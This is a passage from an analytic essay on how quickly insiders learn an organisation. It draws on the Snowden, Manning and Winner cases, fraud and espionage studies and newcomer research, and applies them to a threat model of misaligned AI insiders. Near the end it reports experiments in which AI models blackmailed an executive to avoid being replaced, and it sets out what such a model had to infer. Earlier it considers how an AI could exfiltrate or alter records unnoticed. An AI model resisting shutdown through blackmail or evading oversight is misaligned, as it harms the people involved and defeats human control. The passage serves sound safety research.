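An insider who collects in bulk takes whatever is within reach and leaves the sorting for later, perhaps to other people. An insider who uses information selectively picks out a particular fact because of what they can do with it. Ames chose which cases to mention in his first letter to the KGB, and a bad choice might have ruined him. Snowden collected in bulk, so copying a blank document only used up a little storage space.

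Somebody still has to understand the files before they are useful. Snowden later said he had carefully evaluated every document he disclosed, but when the comedian John Oliver pressed him in 2015 on whether he had read them all, he replied only that he understood what he had turned over. Electrospaces notes that about a dozen journalists and their assistants worked on the archive for more than five years and may still not have understood all of it. Early articles contained errors, including the claim that the NSA had "direct access" to Facebook's and Google's servers. These errors did not undo the leak, because the journalists could correct them after Snowden was out of reach.

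Insiders need different kinds of knowledge for different plans. An AI system that only wanted to pass its employer's files to an outsider would be in something like Snowden's position, and could succeed while understanding little of what the files contained. If it wanted to alter records without anyone noticing, it would have to know which records people rely on and who compares them with what. That is closer to Ames's problem, and Snowden's 15 weeks in Hawaii are poor evidence of how long it would take to solve.

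Snowden did make some selective use of what he learned. The clearest example is his choice of the Booz Allen job. He told the *South China Morning Post* that he took it because it gave him access to lists of machines the NSA had hacked, and Greenwald writes that he accepted a pay cut to get it. Knowing which jobs give access to which files is situated knowledge, and Snowden acted on it after a year in Hawaii.

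A less certain example comes from the committee, which says that in September 2012 Snowden passed a test for a job in the NSA's hacking unit after finding the questions and answers among his downloads. Gellman doubts this because the test was for new military recruits and Snowden was an experienced engineer. The committee's footnote cites a magazine article quoting the NSA's deputy director, which is better evidence than rumour but still one side's account.

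### Noticed but not suspected

In June 2012, within three months of arriving in Hawaii, Snowden installed a software patch on a group of servers that supported the NSA's classified networks. The patch was meant to fix a vulnerability, but it crashed the servers, and several NSA sites lost network access. A senior technical manager e-mailed a number of administrators to ask who had installed the patch, and sarcastically criticised that person for not testing it first.

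Snowden replied to everyone on 21 June, added the deputy head of the technical services directorate to the exchange, and accused the manager of "evasion and finger-pointing". The official who managed the contract rebuked him the next day. Snowden apologised on 25 June. The manager accepted, explaining that he had objected to how far up the agency the message went, not to its content. Snowden began the mass downloading 17 days later.

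In tweets quoted by The Washington Times (2016), Snowden gave a more flattering version. He said he had reported a critical problem with software updates to senior management and been reprimanded for it, which did not "say good things about going through 'proper channels' at NSA". He did not say in that tweet who had installed the patch.

People at several sites noticed the failure caused by Snowden's patch, and his superiors knew he was to blame, but they had no reason to take away his access. The patch was an honest mistake of a kind administrators sometimes make, and his rudeness was familiar too. A misaligned AI system that broke something early on might likewise get a reputation for carelessness but keep its permissions.

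The other moment involved the copying more directly. Sometime in 2012, a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive held far more than most people's and asked what he was doing. The committee blacked out his exact reply but says he described a task consistent with his job. In his memoir, Snowden also mentions a complaint about his storage use. He writes that he responded by offering to share his collection with colleagues, and that his boss then approved Heartbeat, an automated service to gather new documents from across the intelligence agencies. He says nearly everything he gave to journalists came through Heartbeat. The unredacted text of the committee's review does not mention the service, so this account rests on his word.

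Nobody seems to have connected any of this with a leak. Booz Allen started looking for Snowden on 3 June 2013, after he failed to return from leave, and reported him to the NSA on the day the first article appeared. By then he had gone almost 11 months without anyone stopping him, probably partly because his activity looked normal and partly because the NSA's precautions were weak. The committee concluded that relatively simple changes would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he could take, and that the agency had not finished making some of them a year after the leak.

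### What Snowden and the committee dispute

The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid interfering with a possible trial. Its staff instead spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. A colleague's opinion of him therefore passed through at least two other people before it reached the committee, which is a good reason to trust the review's dates more than its description of his character.

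Gellman is not a neutral critic, since Snowden gave him files too, and he wrote when only a short summary was public. But some of his objections have held up well. The summary accused Snowden of lying about an Army injury and a school qualification. Gellman cited a state diploma from June 2004 and Army papers that recorded stress fractures in both legs. The Intercept later reported that the full review contained evidence against the summary on these points.

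They also disagree about when and why he decided to act. Snowden once said his "breaking point" was the March 2013 testimony in which James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, denied to Congress that the NSA knowingly collected data on millions of Americans. The downloads began eight months earlier, so the testimony cannot have prompted them. The committee's sequence instead begins with the June reprimand. The downloads started within three weeks of the reprimand, but that does not show that it caused them.

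In his memoir, Snowden dates his first suspicions to Japan in 2009. He writes that in Hawaii he set out to read about surveillance before he thought of copying anything. The committee's evidence partly supports his account. A colleague from an earlier posting remembered him saying that the government had gone too far, but a colleague from Hawaii recalled that he had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work. He may have taken 20 days or three years to act, depending on whose account one believes.

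The committee says that Snowden did tremendous damage, that most of the documents had nothing to do with privacy, and that he has been in contact with Russian intelligence since reaching Moscow. He denies the contact. Gellman accepts that the leak did some harm but thinks it did much more good, and he asks whether it counts as damage when companies encrypt their links to keep the NSA out. Outsiders can't easily check the extent of the harm, because the intelligence agencies had assessed only a small part of the material and the committee blacked out most of its examples.

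Whether he was a whistleblower is also disputed. The committee found no evidence that he took legal or moral concerns to any oversight body, and it cites his failing a training course on the privacy rules to suggest that he barely understood them. In emptywheel's *Why Is HPSCI’s Snowden Report So Inexcusably Shitty?*, a journalist who had studied the NSA's e-mails about that course finds too many irregularities in the story to accept it without further proof. The dispute doesn't affect how long he had been in his job or what knowledge he needed, and either way he deliberately used his access against his employer's wishes.

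### Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner

Chelsea Manning, then known as Bradley, was a US Army intelligence analyst who gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents. Army judges, in an appeal opinion published by FindLaw, record that Manning deployed to a base in Iraq on 11 October 2009. By Manning's own account to the court, the first disclosure came on 3 February 2010, less than four months later. A charge sheet from the U.S. Army (2011) alleges that the conduct began on about 1 November, three weeks after the deployment. Earlier service again lengthens the learning time. Manning (2013), in *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, describes finishing analyst training in August 2008 and working extensively with reports of "significant activities" soon after reaching Fort Drum, New York, that month. Collections of such reports from Iraq and Afghanistan were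 the first material Manning sent, so the relevant experience was nearer 17 months than four. Manning had also taught security during training, with a slide show in June 2008 that warned against putting sensitive information on the internet. Like Snowden, Manning collected documents in bulk, but Manning used the same kind of document every day and knew much better than Snowden what was in the collection.

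Reality Winner leaked a single document. According to the FBI affidavit in her case, she started work for a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia on about 13 February 2017, and on about 9 May she printed a classified report, which she then posted to a news outlet. That interval of 12 weeks is the shortest of the three, but she had already learned to handle intelligence reports during about six years as an Air Force linguist. The report described Russian attempts to hack into American election systems, and its importance would have been obvious to anyone who followed the news. She seems to have understood much less about how the NSA would trace it. After the outlet showed the government a copy, investigators found that only six people had printed the report and that, of those six, only Winner had e-mailed the outlet from her work computer. The FBI arrested her on 3 June, less than four weeks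 after she printed the report.

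## What collections of insider cases show about length of service

Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for 23 years when he betrayed it, and Reality Winner had been in her job for 12 weeks when she printed the report she leaked. Someone could use single cases to argue for either slow or fast learning just by choosing the right person. Collections of cases partly solve this problem because researchers measure dozens of insiders in the same way. One widely available figure from such work is that employees commit their first fraud more than five years after being hired, on average, though this doesn't measure how long an insider needs to learn an organisation.

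### Sixty-seven frauds

The five-year figure comes from the fraud study by Cummings and colleagues of CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They took 67 frauds by insiders from the files of the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, and added 13 frauds by outsiders for comparison. All 80 dated from 2005 or later, and most of the victims were banks, insurers and other financial firms. The researchers counted only insiders who had used information technology, which excluded tellers who simply took money from a cash drawer. They also wanted reliable proof, and all but one of the 67 cases ended in a finding of guilt. They supplemented the files with press reports, court databases and interviews with investigators.

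For 47 of the insiders, the researchers could date each step from hiring to the report to law enforcement. On average, the first known fraud came more than five years after hiring and was detected almost 32 months later. The victims then waited nearly five months before asking law enforcement for help.

A few very long careers can pull these averages well above what is typical. Suppose five employees first steal after one, one, two, two and twenty years. The average is 5.2 years, although four of the five first stole within two years. The published timeline doesn't show whether the 47 cases looked like this or clustered around year five.

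The 32-month figure may also overstate how long a typical fraud lasted. In a larger set of 61 cases, which could include outsiders as well as insiders, the median length was 6 months for frauds that used people's personal data and 19 months for the rest, so the median for the whole set was at most 19 months. Long frauds may leave more records, making every stage easier to date.

Longer frauds cost only a little more. Frauds that lasted less than 32 months caused an average loss of about $383,000, against $479,000 for longer ones, and Cummings and colleagues found no definite correlation between length and loss. The long frauds usually consisted of many small thefts. The average was 58 thefts, excluding one extreme case with 756.

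### Three employees who learn equally fast

Three invented employees, Anna, Ben and Carla, join the same insurance company on the same day and do the same work. After six months, each knows that nobody checks refunds below £200 and could steal from the company without much risk.

In a hypothetical example, Anna has gambling debts and starts stealing from her employer at the end of her first year. Ben starts at the end of his fifth, after his side business fails. Carla starts at the end of her ninth, after the company promotes someone she trained. A researcher using their personnel files would find an average of five years between hiring and first fraud, although each of them took only six months to learn how to commit it.

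Tenure sets only an upper limit on learning time because part of it may be spent waiting for a motive or an opportunity, as with the clerk who moved from the post room to the payments desk. Anna's figure is the most useful of the three because it is the lowest limit, and adding Ben and Carla to the sample makes the estimate worse. Getting closer to six months would require measuring what employees know as they learn it, whether or not they ever steal.

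Even the upper limit holds only if the insider knew enough when they acted. If Anna had started in her second week, before she knew about the £200 limit, her manager might have caught her at once. We could then infer nothing from her two weeks about how quickly a person can learn to steal safely, because she hadn't learned it.

Human insiders seem to spend much of their service without any wish to offend. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a study by the US Defense Department's personnel security researchers, examined 83 people convicted of crimes that involved taking the department's material without permission. It found evidence that only nine had chosen a career or job with that intention. Twenty had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a security clearance, that contributed to their decision. *Espionage Against the United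 States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150 American spies, about a quarter of whom had gone through a personal crisis in the months before they decided to spy. A crisis such as a divorce or a death can come in any year of a career, and it doesn't add to what the person knows about the organisation's systems.

Benjamin Bishop, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, was 59 and working as a contractor at a military headquarters in Hawaii when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information, including details of nuclear war plans. His long service may have got him the job and the clearance, but the timing of his offence depended on when he met her.

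### What the fraudsters needed to know

If most of the five years was spent waiting, the frauds should have been fairly easy to learn. Much of what Cummings and colleagues found suggests that they were. In 57 of the 80 cases, the offender used current or former work access, or got round a procedure by non-technical means. Only six cases involved people in technical jobs, three of them on a help desk. Several insiders sent fraudulent wire transfers through the usual system, which the researchers say took neither much technical skill nor extensive knowledge of the controls. They also summarise an earlier study of 23 incidents in banking and finance, which found that 87 per cent of the insiders had used ordinary system commands.

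Some frauds did require situated knowledge. More than one insider altered customers' bank statements to hide the missing money, then delivered the statements by hand. At least one was a manager who broke the bank's rules by doing this and presented it as good customer service. He needed to know which document would expose him and what excuse his colleagues would accept. A lead software developer at a credit card company learned how a check in its rewards scheme stopped corporate accounts from earning points. He guessed a colleague's weak password, built a way round the check, and turned some of the 46 million points he collected into $300,000. His job had probably taught him where the check was.

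### What long service adds

Even so, there is some evidence that long service makes an insider more dangerous. Cummings and colleagues compared 31 managers with 30 insiders who had no supervisory role. The managers' frauds caused a median loss of about $200,000 and lasted 33 months on average, compared with $112,000 and 18 months for the others. The difference in mean loss is far greater, at $1.5 million against $288,000, but one fraud of $28 million accounts for much of it.

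The researchers suggest that managers did more harm because they could see more and fewer people supervised them. They also describe a cycle in which loyal service earns promotion and trust. An employer that trusts a manager may relax its checks and grant more privileges. It then sees fewer signs of fraud and trusts the manager even more. The manager also learns where the checks are weak. The researchers built this hypothesis from the cases and present it for others to test. If it is right, long service brings trust, privileges and looser checks as well as knowledge. In one of their examples, an accountant worked so well that her employer put her in sole charge of two clients' accounts. She then invented an employee for one client's payroll and collected the wages for six years. The main thing she needed to know was that nobody else looked at the accounts, and she could have learned that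 on her first day in sole charge.

Employees who stole personal data, such as customers' account details, had served 7.5 years on average when their employer dismissed them, compared with 11.2 years for the other fraudsters. They also caused a lower median loss, at $52,000 against $186,000, although the loss figures include some outsiders. Copying a customer's details may well take less learning than falsifying accounts, but age and rank could also explain the shorter service. The data thieves had a median age of 30 against 40, so many had not had time for a long career, and they were less often managers. Both tenure figures run to the dismissal, so they include the months or years of the fraud itself.

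### Two hundred and nine spies

The largest collection of espionage cases discussed here comes from the US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) describes its records on 209 people who began spying between 1947 and 2015. Researchers built the collection from press reports, books and other public sources. Several coders used a detailed codebook to record each person's background, job, clearance, motives, methods and punishment. Most of the people had been convicted of espionage or a closely related offence. The collection also includes people who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to.

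Herbig divides the 209 by the date on which they began, so that the circumstances in which they made the decision can be compared.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Aged under 30 at the start | 38% | 55% | 16% |
| Aged 40 or over at the start | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| In the uniformed military | 50% | 47% | 24% |
| Government contractors | 12% | 11% | 21% |
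| No security clearance at the start | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Stopped before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Herbig's tables of personal attributes and employment give ages, jobs and clearances, but not length of service. Age is a poor substitute, because a soldier of 28 may have served for ten years and a contractor of 50 for only a month. The rise in age after 1990 could mean that spies were waiting longer before they began spying, or that fewer of them were young soldiers. The last row of the table doesn't help either, because it measures how long people spied.

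Length of service hardly applies to many of the 209. Of the 62 who had no clearance when they began, 21 relied on an accomplice with access to secrets, and 16 passed on unclassified information. The occupations in the most recent group include a pizza parlour clerk and a taekwondo instructor. Ten people, including the dismissed CIA trainee Edward Lee Howard, worked from memory after losing their access.

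The most informative people in such a collection would be those who took a job in order to spy, because they already had a motive. One example is Kendall Myers, an American academic who was recruited with his wife by a Cuban intelligence officer and told to look for work that would give him access to secrets. The couple had been spying for Cuba since 1978, according to Herbig, but Myers didn't move from contract teaching to a State Department post with a Secret clearance until 1985. He had a motive but had to wait for the right job, so his case still gives no clean measure of learning.

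One finding does suggest that experience helps. Herbig and Wiskoff report that the spies who managed to pass on information were older and better educated than those the authorities stopped at the first attempt. But three-quarters of the failures came in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets. Outside help also mattered, as all but one of the people recruited by a foreign intelligence service passed something on. A professional handler can tell a recruit what to take and how to deliver it, which makes the recruit's own knowledge less important.

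### Newcomers who acted quickly

Both espionage studies include people who did serious harm very soon after starting a job. William Kampiles joined the CIA as a trainee in March 1977, in his early twenties, and worked as a watch officer, routing intelligence reports. He resigned that November after a poor evaluation. When he left, he took from his shelf a top secret manual for the KH-11, then the most advanced American surveillance satellite, and he later sold it to a Soviet military attaché in Greece for $3,000.

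Randy Jeffries needed even less time. In 1985 he had been a messenger for two months at a Washington company that transcribed congressional testimony, some of it secret. He had no clearance, but part of his job was to tear up old papers and put them in an alley dumpster. He set aside a stack of classified pages and took them home.

Both men took their material easily because their employers were careless. A later search found that 12 other copies of the KH-11 manual were missing, and Jeffries's employer had lied to government auditors about its security procedures. Neither theft required more than a few weeks' familiarity with the workplace.

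Jeffries and Kampiles did much worse at the next stage. Jeffries telephoned the Soviet Military Office to say he was coming, and the FBI noted his visit. FBI officers then posed as Soviets and invited him to a hotel, where he told them that he had already handed over more than 40 pages and wanted $5,000. Kampiles wrote to the CIA himself and presented the sale as a trick on the Soviets, but eventually confessed that he had done it out of spite. These are the early, visible failures that the objection to the insider argument predicts, but they came too late to protect the documents. They also had little to do with ignorance of the employer. Jeffries failed because he did not understand how closely the FBI watched Soviet offices, and two more years as a messenger would probably not have taught him that.

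A vice president of a credit union in the CERT fraud study lasted longer. He began charging personal expenses to his company credit card soon after he was hired and continued throughout his employment. He invented invoices to justify cash advances and claimed that restaurant bills were for staff meals. He may have learned much of what he needed in earlier jobs, since expense claims work much the same way everywhere.

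### Jérôme Kerviel's earlier job

An employee can also bring knowledge from an earlier post with the same employer. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, made unauthorised bets on European share indices and hid them behind fictitious trades. In January 2008 the bank announced that closing his positions had cost it €4.9 billion.

Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 and first worked in its middle office, which processes and checks traders' deals. He became a trader in 2005, and the bank's inquiry traced his first unauthorised positions to the same year. He therefore began within months of becoming a trader but about five years after joining the bank, and he had spent much of that time learning from middle office staff how the bank checked trades.

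Société Générale said that Kerviel's knowledge of its controls, gained in the middle office, had helped him hide the positions. That is plausible, but the bank had a reason to stress his inside knowledge, because doing so made its own supervision look less negligent. Kerviel has always maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. If he is right, he had less to hide than the bank believed, and the case is weaker evidence that he needed what he learned in the middle office.

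### The people missing from the files

Every insider in these collections was caught, or at least came to the authorities' attention. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased their sample. Many victims never go to the police, because prosecution is difficult and expensive, sentences are often mild, and the publicity is bad for business. The cases that reach court tend to be those in which the victim had lost enough to make prosecution worthwhile or needed police powers to stop the fraud.

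A clerk who steals £300 in her third week and gets caught in her fourth will probably lose her job without anyone calling the police. If this happens often, collections of insider cases leave out many newcomers who failed early, so the average tenure in them is too high and early failure looks rarer than it is. The collections also leave out insiders whom nobody ever suspected, who could have been there for three months or thirty years. Leaving them out could raise or lower the average, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

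Government policy has a similar effect on the espionage figures. Under a secret 1954 agreement, the CIA alone decided whether to refer employees suspected of crimes to the Justice Department. Herbig and Wiskoff note that few cases from the intelligence agencies became public while the agreement was in force. President Ford ended it in 1976, and the next administration began to favour prosecution. In the 1980s the authorities arrested 62 Americans for espionage-related crimes. More Americans may have been spying by then, but Herbig and Wiskoff think the change in policy was the main reason for the apparent rise. A long-serving officer whom the CIA quietly eased out in 1960 would be missing from their collection.

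The collections also lack a comparison with honest staff. If half of a bank's employees have been there for more than five years, one would expect them to commit about half of its frauds even if length of service made no difference. Cummings and colleagues raise the same problem about sex. Women committed 44 of the 67 insider frauds, but they think this may only reflect how many women held the relevant jobs. To find out whether employees are more likely to commit fraud in their fifth year than in their first, one would need to know how many reached each year without committing any.

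## How long honest newcomers take to learn an organisation

Criminal cases can't show how long an insider needs to learn an organisation, because an offender's years of service may include a long wait for a motive. Most new employees want to do the job well as soon as they can and don't need to hide how much they know, so researchers can study their learning directly. Studies of newcomers suggest that a skilled person can find their way around one small task within hours and settle into an ordinary job within months. Becoming fluent in the most important work of a large project may take years.

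### Software developers

Software projects are a good place to study newcomers because their tools record who made each change and when. Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus used such records in a 2010 study of how developers become fluent. The number of tasks a developer finished each month levelled off within a few months in small and medium-sized projects, but took up to 12 months to level off in large ones. When they adjusted for task difficulty, however, productivity kept rising throughout the three years they measured.

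Both results can be true. A developer might close ten bug reports in her sixth month and ten in her thirtieth, so a simple count would show no progress. But the first ten could be spelling mistakes in menus, and the later ten could be faults that would have crashed the program.

*Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data*, a later paper by Zhou and Mockus (2014), summarises the earlier result as three years to become fluent at central tasks in a big project. Some of that time may not be spent learning, because developers can show fluency at central tasks only after somebody agrees to give them those tasks, and that depends on trust as well as knowledge. Zhou and Mockus also warn that published findings about how people work often weaken or disappear as more data come in, and that the human factors vary greatly between projects.

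Newcomers may learn slowly partly because so much of what they need to know is unwritten. Zhou and Mockus use the term "micro-practices" for the small habits by which people on a project test code, sort bug reports or help newcomers. These habits are usually undocumented or wrongly documented, and developers learn them by doing the work. It therefore seems hard to learn an organisation from its files.

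But an unwritten habit can still leave a record. Suppose an engineer must approve changes to the customer database. This rule isn't in any manual, but her name is on all of the last 300 changes. A careful reader of the change log could work out the rule without meeting her. Zhou and Mockus propose to recover micro-practices in roughly this way, from version histories, bug trackers and e-mail.

Their own work on bug reports suggests how well learning from records might work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has more than 85 products that depend heavily on one another, and someone must decide which product each report concerns. Volunteers who were not developers chose the wrong product 29 per cent of the time, and developers did so 18 per cent of the time. The researchers built a statistical model that learned from past decisions and estimated which new ones were likely to be wrong.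 It was useful at Gnome, another open-source project, but did not work well at Mozilla, perhaps because Mozilla relies more on volunteers. Someone who learns from records may therefore have to start again at each organisation.

### Tasks, roles and colleagues

Most jobs leave less of a record than programming does, so researchers usually ask newcomers and their managers how things are going. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 183 samples of new employees. It looked at whether newcomers had the skills and confidence to do their tasks ("task mastery"), understood what their job required ("role clarity") and had built relationships with established staff ("social acceptance").

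The results are mostly correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. By the standard Bauer and colleagues adopt, a correlation above 0.26 is large.

| | Correlation with seeking information | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|---|
| Task mastery | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Role clarity | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Social acceptance | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Social acceptance is almost as closely related to performance as task mastery is. One explanation is that friendly colleagues tell newcomers things they need to know. Another is that people like working with someone who is good at the job. The correlation is consistent with both.

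These figures do not separate what newcomers learn from documents from what they learn from colleagues. The closest evidence compares ways of introducing people to a job. Training newcomers as a group, away from the normal workplace, correlated at only 0.10 with task mastery, while giving them experienced colleagues as role models and affirming their identity correlated at 0.29. Telling newcomers the order and timetable of their introduction, which an employer could easily put in writing, correlated at 0.43 with role clarity but only 0.23 with task mastery. So role clarity is probably the easiest of the three to get from documents. Task mastery seems to need colleagues too, or at least practice, and social acceptance can hardly come from anyone but colleagues.

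Bauer and colleagues then estimated each influence's effect while controlling for the others. Seeking information was no longer related to task mastery or role clarity, and was only weakly related to social acceptance. Mentoring and support from established staff remained related to all three. In a few studies that also measured whether staff undermined newcomers, the correlations were strongly negative, between −0.39 and −0.50. New employees apparently depend a good deal on the goodwill of existing staff.

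Length of service had little or no relationship with any of the three. This is weaker evidence of fast learning than it sounds, because everyone in these studies was fairly new and their lengths of service can't have differed much. Only 40 per cent of the studies included information from anyone besides the newcomers, so much of the evidence is newcomers' opinions of their own progress, and they may feel clear about their jobs but be wrong.

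Studies of how newcomers learn an organisation tend to follow them for months rather than years. *Organizational Socialization as a Learning Process* (1992) surveyed 151 newcomers after an average of 17 weeks and again several months later. The newcomers used some sources of information more than others, and some sources helped them gain more knowledge than others did. *Jump-Starting the Socialization Experience* (2020) followed 985 recruits to a large technology company from their first day to the end of their first year. The time newcomers need probably varies by job. *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?* cites the organisational researcher Blake Ashforth, who proposed that it depends mainly on how complex the job is.

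### What context is worth to a skilled person

A small experiment comes closer to isolating situated knowledge, because people with it and people without it did the same work. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran the experiment to see how its measurements compared with real work, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The researchers took five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories and split one in two. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve each issue, then gave the same issues to outside contractors. METR's contractors were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average.

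Only four of the six tasks have times for both groups. A score of 1 meant the maintainers could accept the work as it was, 0.75 meant it was acceptable despite small flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Correct a statistical calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
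| Second half of the divided issue (contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers, so context clearly helps skilled people a lot. The differences in minutes vary much less, from 64 to 93. The extra time looks more like a fixed period of finding their way around than slowness at every step, although the contractor on the statistical task had not really finished. If the extra time is fixed, the ratio would shrink on longer tasks. There is no contractor time for the one long task, which took a maintainer almost four hours.

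Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 attempts at other tasks, which METR had designed to need little context. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This supports the idea that getting started takes a fixed amount of time, however long the task is.

Some of the knowledge the contractors lacked was general rather than specific to METR. They often had to look up tools and techniques they could have learned anywhere, such as a program for managing data or a common statistical method. The AI models that METR tested on the same issues, all released in 2024, had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase rather than with the tools. In about 30 attempts, none of them completed the task of writing comments in ten files.

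When maintainers scored the same solutions, their marks correlated at between 0.88 and 0.91. Contractors' marks correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6, and they took an average of 8 minutes per solution against the maintainers' 3.5. The maintainers evidently shared a sense of what was good enough to accept, which even skilled outsiders did not pick up from the code in front of them. An employee who wanted to slip a harmful change past a reviewer would need to know that standard.

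The experiment did not measure how long the maintainers took to acquire this knowledge. It involved four tasks in one repository, so the ratios could easily differ elsewhere.

### Social Security records in 2025

Newcomers can also get access to information much faster than they learn what it means. Early in 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team the Trump administration set up to cut federal spending, began working with records at the Social Security Administration, which pays American state pensions. They were there on the Trump administration's authority, and the comparison does not assume that they meant any harm.

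In mid-February Elon Musk, DOGE's public face, posted a table of people in the agency's database who had no recorded death. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, it listed about 20 million people over the age of 100, including 1.3 million in their 150s. LEX 18, a Kentucky television station, reports that Musk called it "a HUGE problem" to have tens of millions of dead people marked as alive. President Trump told a news conference on 18 February that the officials responsible were "obviously fraudulent or incompetent", and that Social Security would become very powerful if the government removed those millions of people from it.

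The agency's acting commissioner, Lee Dudek, replied the next day. 401(k) Specialist's *SSA Pushes Back on Claims of Widespread Death Record Fraud* quotes him explaining that these were people with a Social Security number and no recorded date of death, who were "not necessarily receiving benefits". The agency also said it had not paid benefits to anyone aged 115 or over since September 2015. The numbers seem to have come from the Numident, a database of basic details for every Social Security number ever issued, so it covers far more people than the agency pays.

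The agency's inspector general had already investigated the same gap twice. The first report, in 2015, found 6.5 million people aged 112 or over with no recorded death, 13 of whom were still receiving benefits, according to PBS's *Social security numbers active for 6.5 million people aged 112* (2015). The second, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), counted 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death, about 44,000 of whom were receiving payments. Many of those 44,000 could well have been alive, since the Census Bureau estimated that the United States had about 86,000 residents aged 100 or over.

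Most of the 18.9 million had probably died decades earlier, before deaths were reported electronically. In some cases the agency knew about the death but had not entered it in all of its records. One man born in 1901 had two Social Security numbers, and in 1988 staff recorded his death under only one of them. Anyone who saw only the other record would have thought he was still alive.

But Musk had identified a real fault in the records. The SSA Office of the Inspector General warned that the missing death dates made fraud harder to prevent across the government. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and individuals had reported about $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 Social Security numbers belonging to people aged 100 or over, and one number appeared on 405 wage reports. The inspector general recommended corrections in 2023, but the agency disagreed. It had decided after the 2015 report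 that adding presumed deaths would cost between $5.5 million and $9.7 million and bring it little benefit. It also feared that wrongly listing living people as dead might release their personal details.

The inspector general's findings therefore support Musk's complaint about the records, but not Trump's suggestion that millions of these people were a burden on Social Security. Stopping payments to all 18.9 million would have affected about one in 430 of them, and some of those would have been entitled to their pensions.

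The missing context was fairly easy to find in this case, because the inspector general's reports were public and the agency's payment records showed who was receiving money. But a person looking at a column of birth dates has to suspect that it might be misleading before they look for an explanation. The public statements also don't show what individual DOGE staff understood. The staff may have known the limits of the data before Musk and Trump spoke about it.

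### From days to years

Someone who needs only a few local facts may be able to learn them in hours or days. METR's contractors did most of their work correctly on the first attempt, though they took much longer than the maintainers. An ordinary job takes longer to learn. Kwa and colleagues estimate that new employees begin to finish onboarding and produce something of value after around a month, and they cite a personnel magazine's range of a few weeks to more than a year. Central and difficult work, where people have to judge how one part of an organisation affects another, seems to require knowledge that takes years to acquire.

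It's hard to say where a malicious insider would fall in this range. Their task is easier in one way, because they can choose a plan that needs only a few facts and ignore the rest of the job. But honest newcomers rarely have to learn some of those facts. Zhou and Mockus could see when a developer finished a task, but not whether the developer knew which changes reviewers only glanced at. The surveys that Bauer and colleagues combined asked whether people understood their own jobs, which is different from knowing how the organisation would investigate them.

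A malicious insider also has to learn more discreetly. Honest newcomers can ask why a rule exists, and if they break it by accident, a colleague will usually explain it. Someone planning a theft would have to ask carefully who reviews the payments, or find out from the records. METR's contractors risked only a poor mark, so their times include no delay for caution. In the Social Security case, Musk and Trump announced their conclusions in public, and the agency explained its records within days. If an insider had based a secret plan on the same misunderstanding, nobody would have corrected them before they acted.

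## Experiments with AI models in simulated workplaces

Researchers can know everything that an AI model has read in a simulated workplace, which is rarely possible with a new human employee, because they write the model's mailbox and can start it as a newcomer as many times as they like. Some experiments test whether a model will act against a fictional employer, while others only measure how well it navigates one. Both kinds are relevant to premise 4 of the insider argument, that an AI system can turn access into knowledge at least as well as a person can. They suggest that the best models of 2026 can learn useful things about colleagues from a message archive within minutes, but that many models still base answers on false assumptions.

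### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the study *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats* (LLMs are large language models). The experimenters made a model an assistant at a fictional company, with access to e-mail and a goal to pursue on the company's behalf. The software developer Simon Willison's blog post of the same name, *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes an early description of the scenario from Anthropic's report on Claude 4. In it, the e-mails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes a version in which the person having the affair was a male executive, and the model threatened to tell his wife and superiors unless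 he cancelled the shutdown.

The experimenters tested 16 models and found harmful behaviour in those of several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that models in the original study also took harmful actions in stories about corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4, then among the company's most capable models, resorted to blackmail at a rate of up to 96 per cent.

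### What the model had to work out

To make this threat, the model had to find out who was in charge of the replacement and notice that the same man was having an affair. It then had to infer that he would want to hide the affair from his wife and superiors, and that fear of exposure might make him change an unrelated decision. The first two facts are situated knowledge, and the rest is general knowledge about marriage, careers and blackmail.

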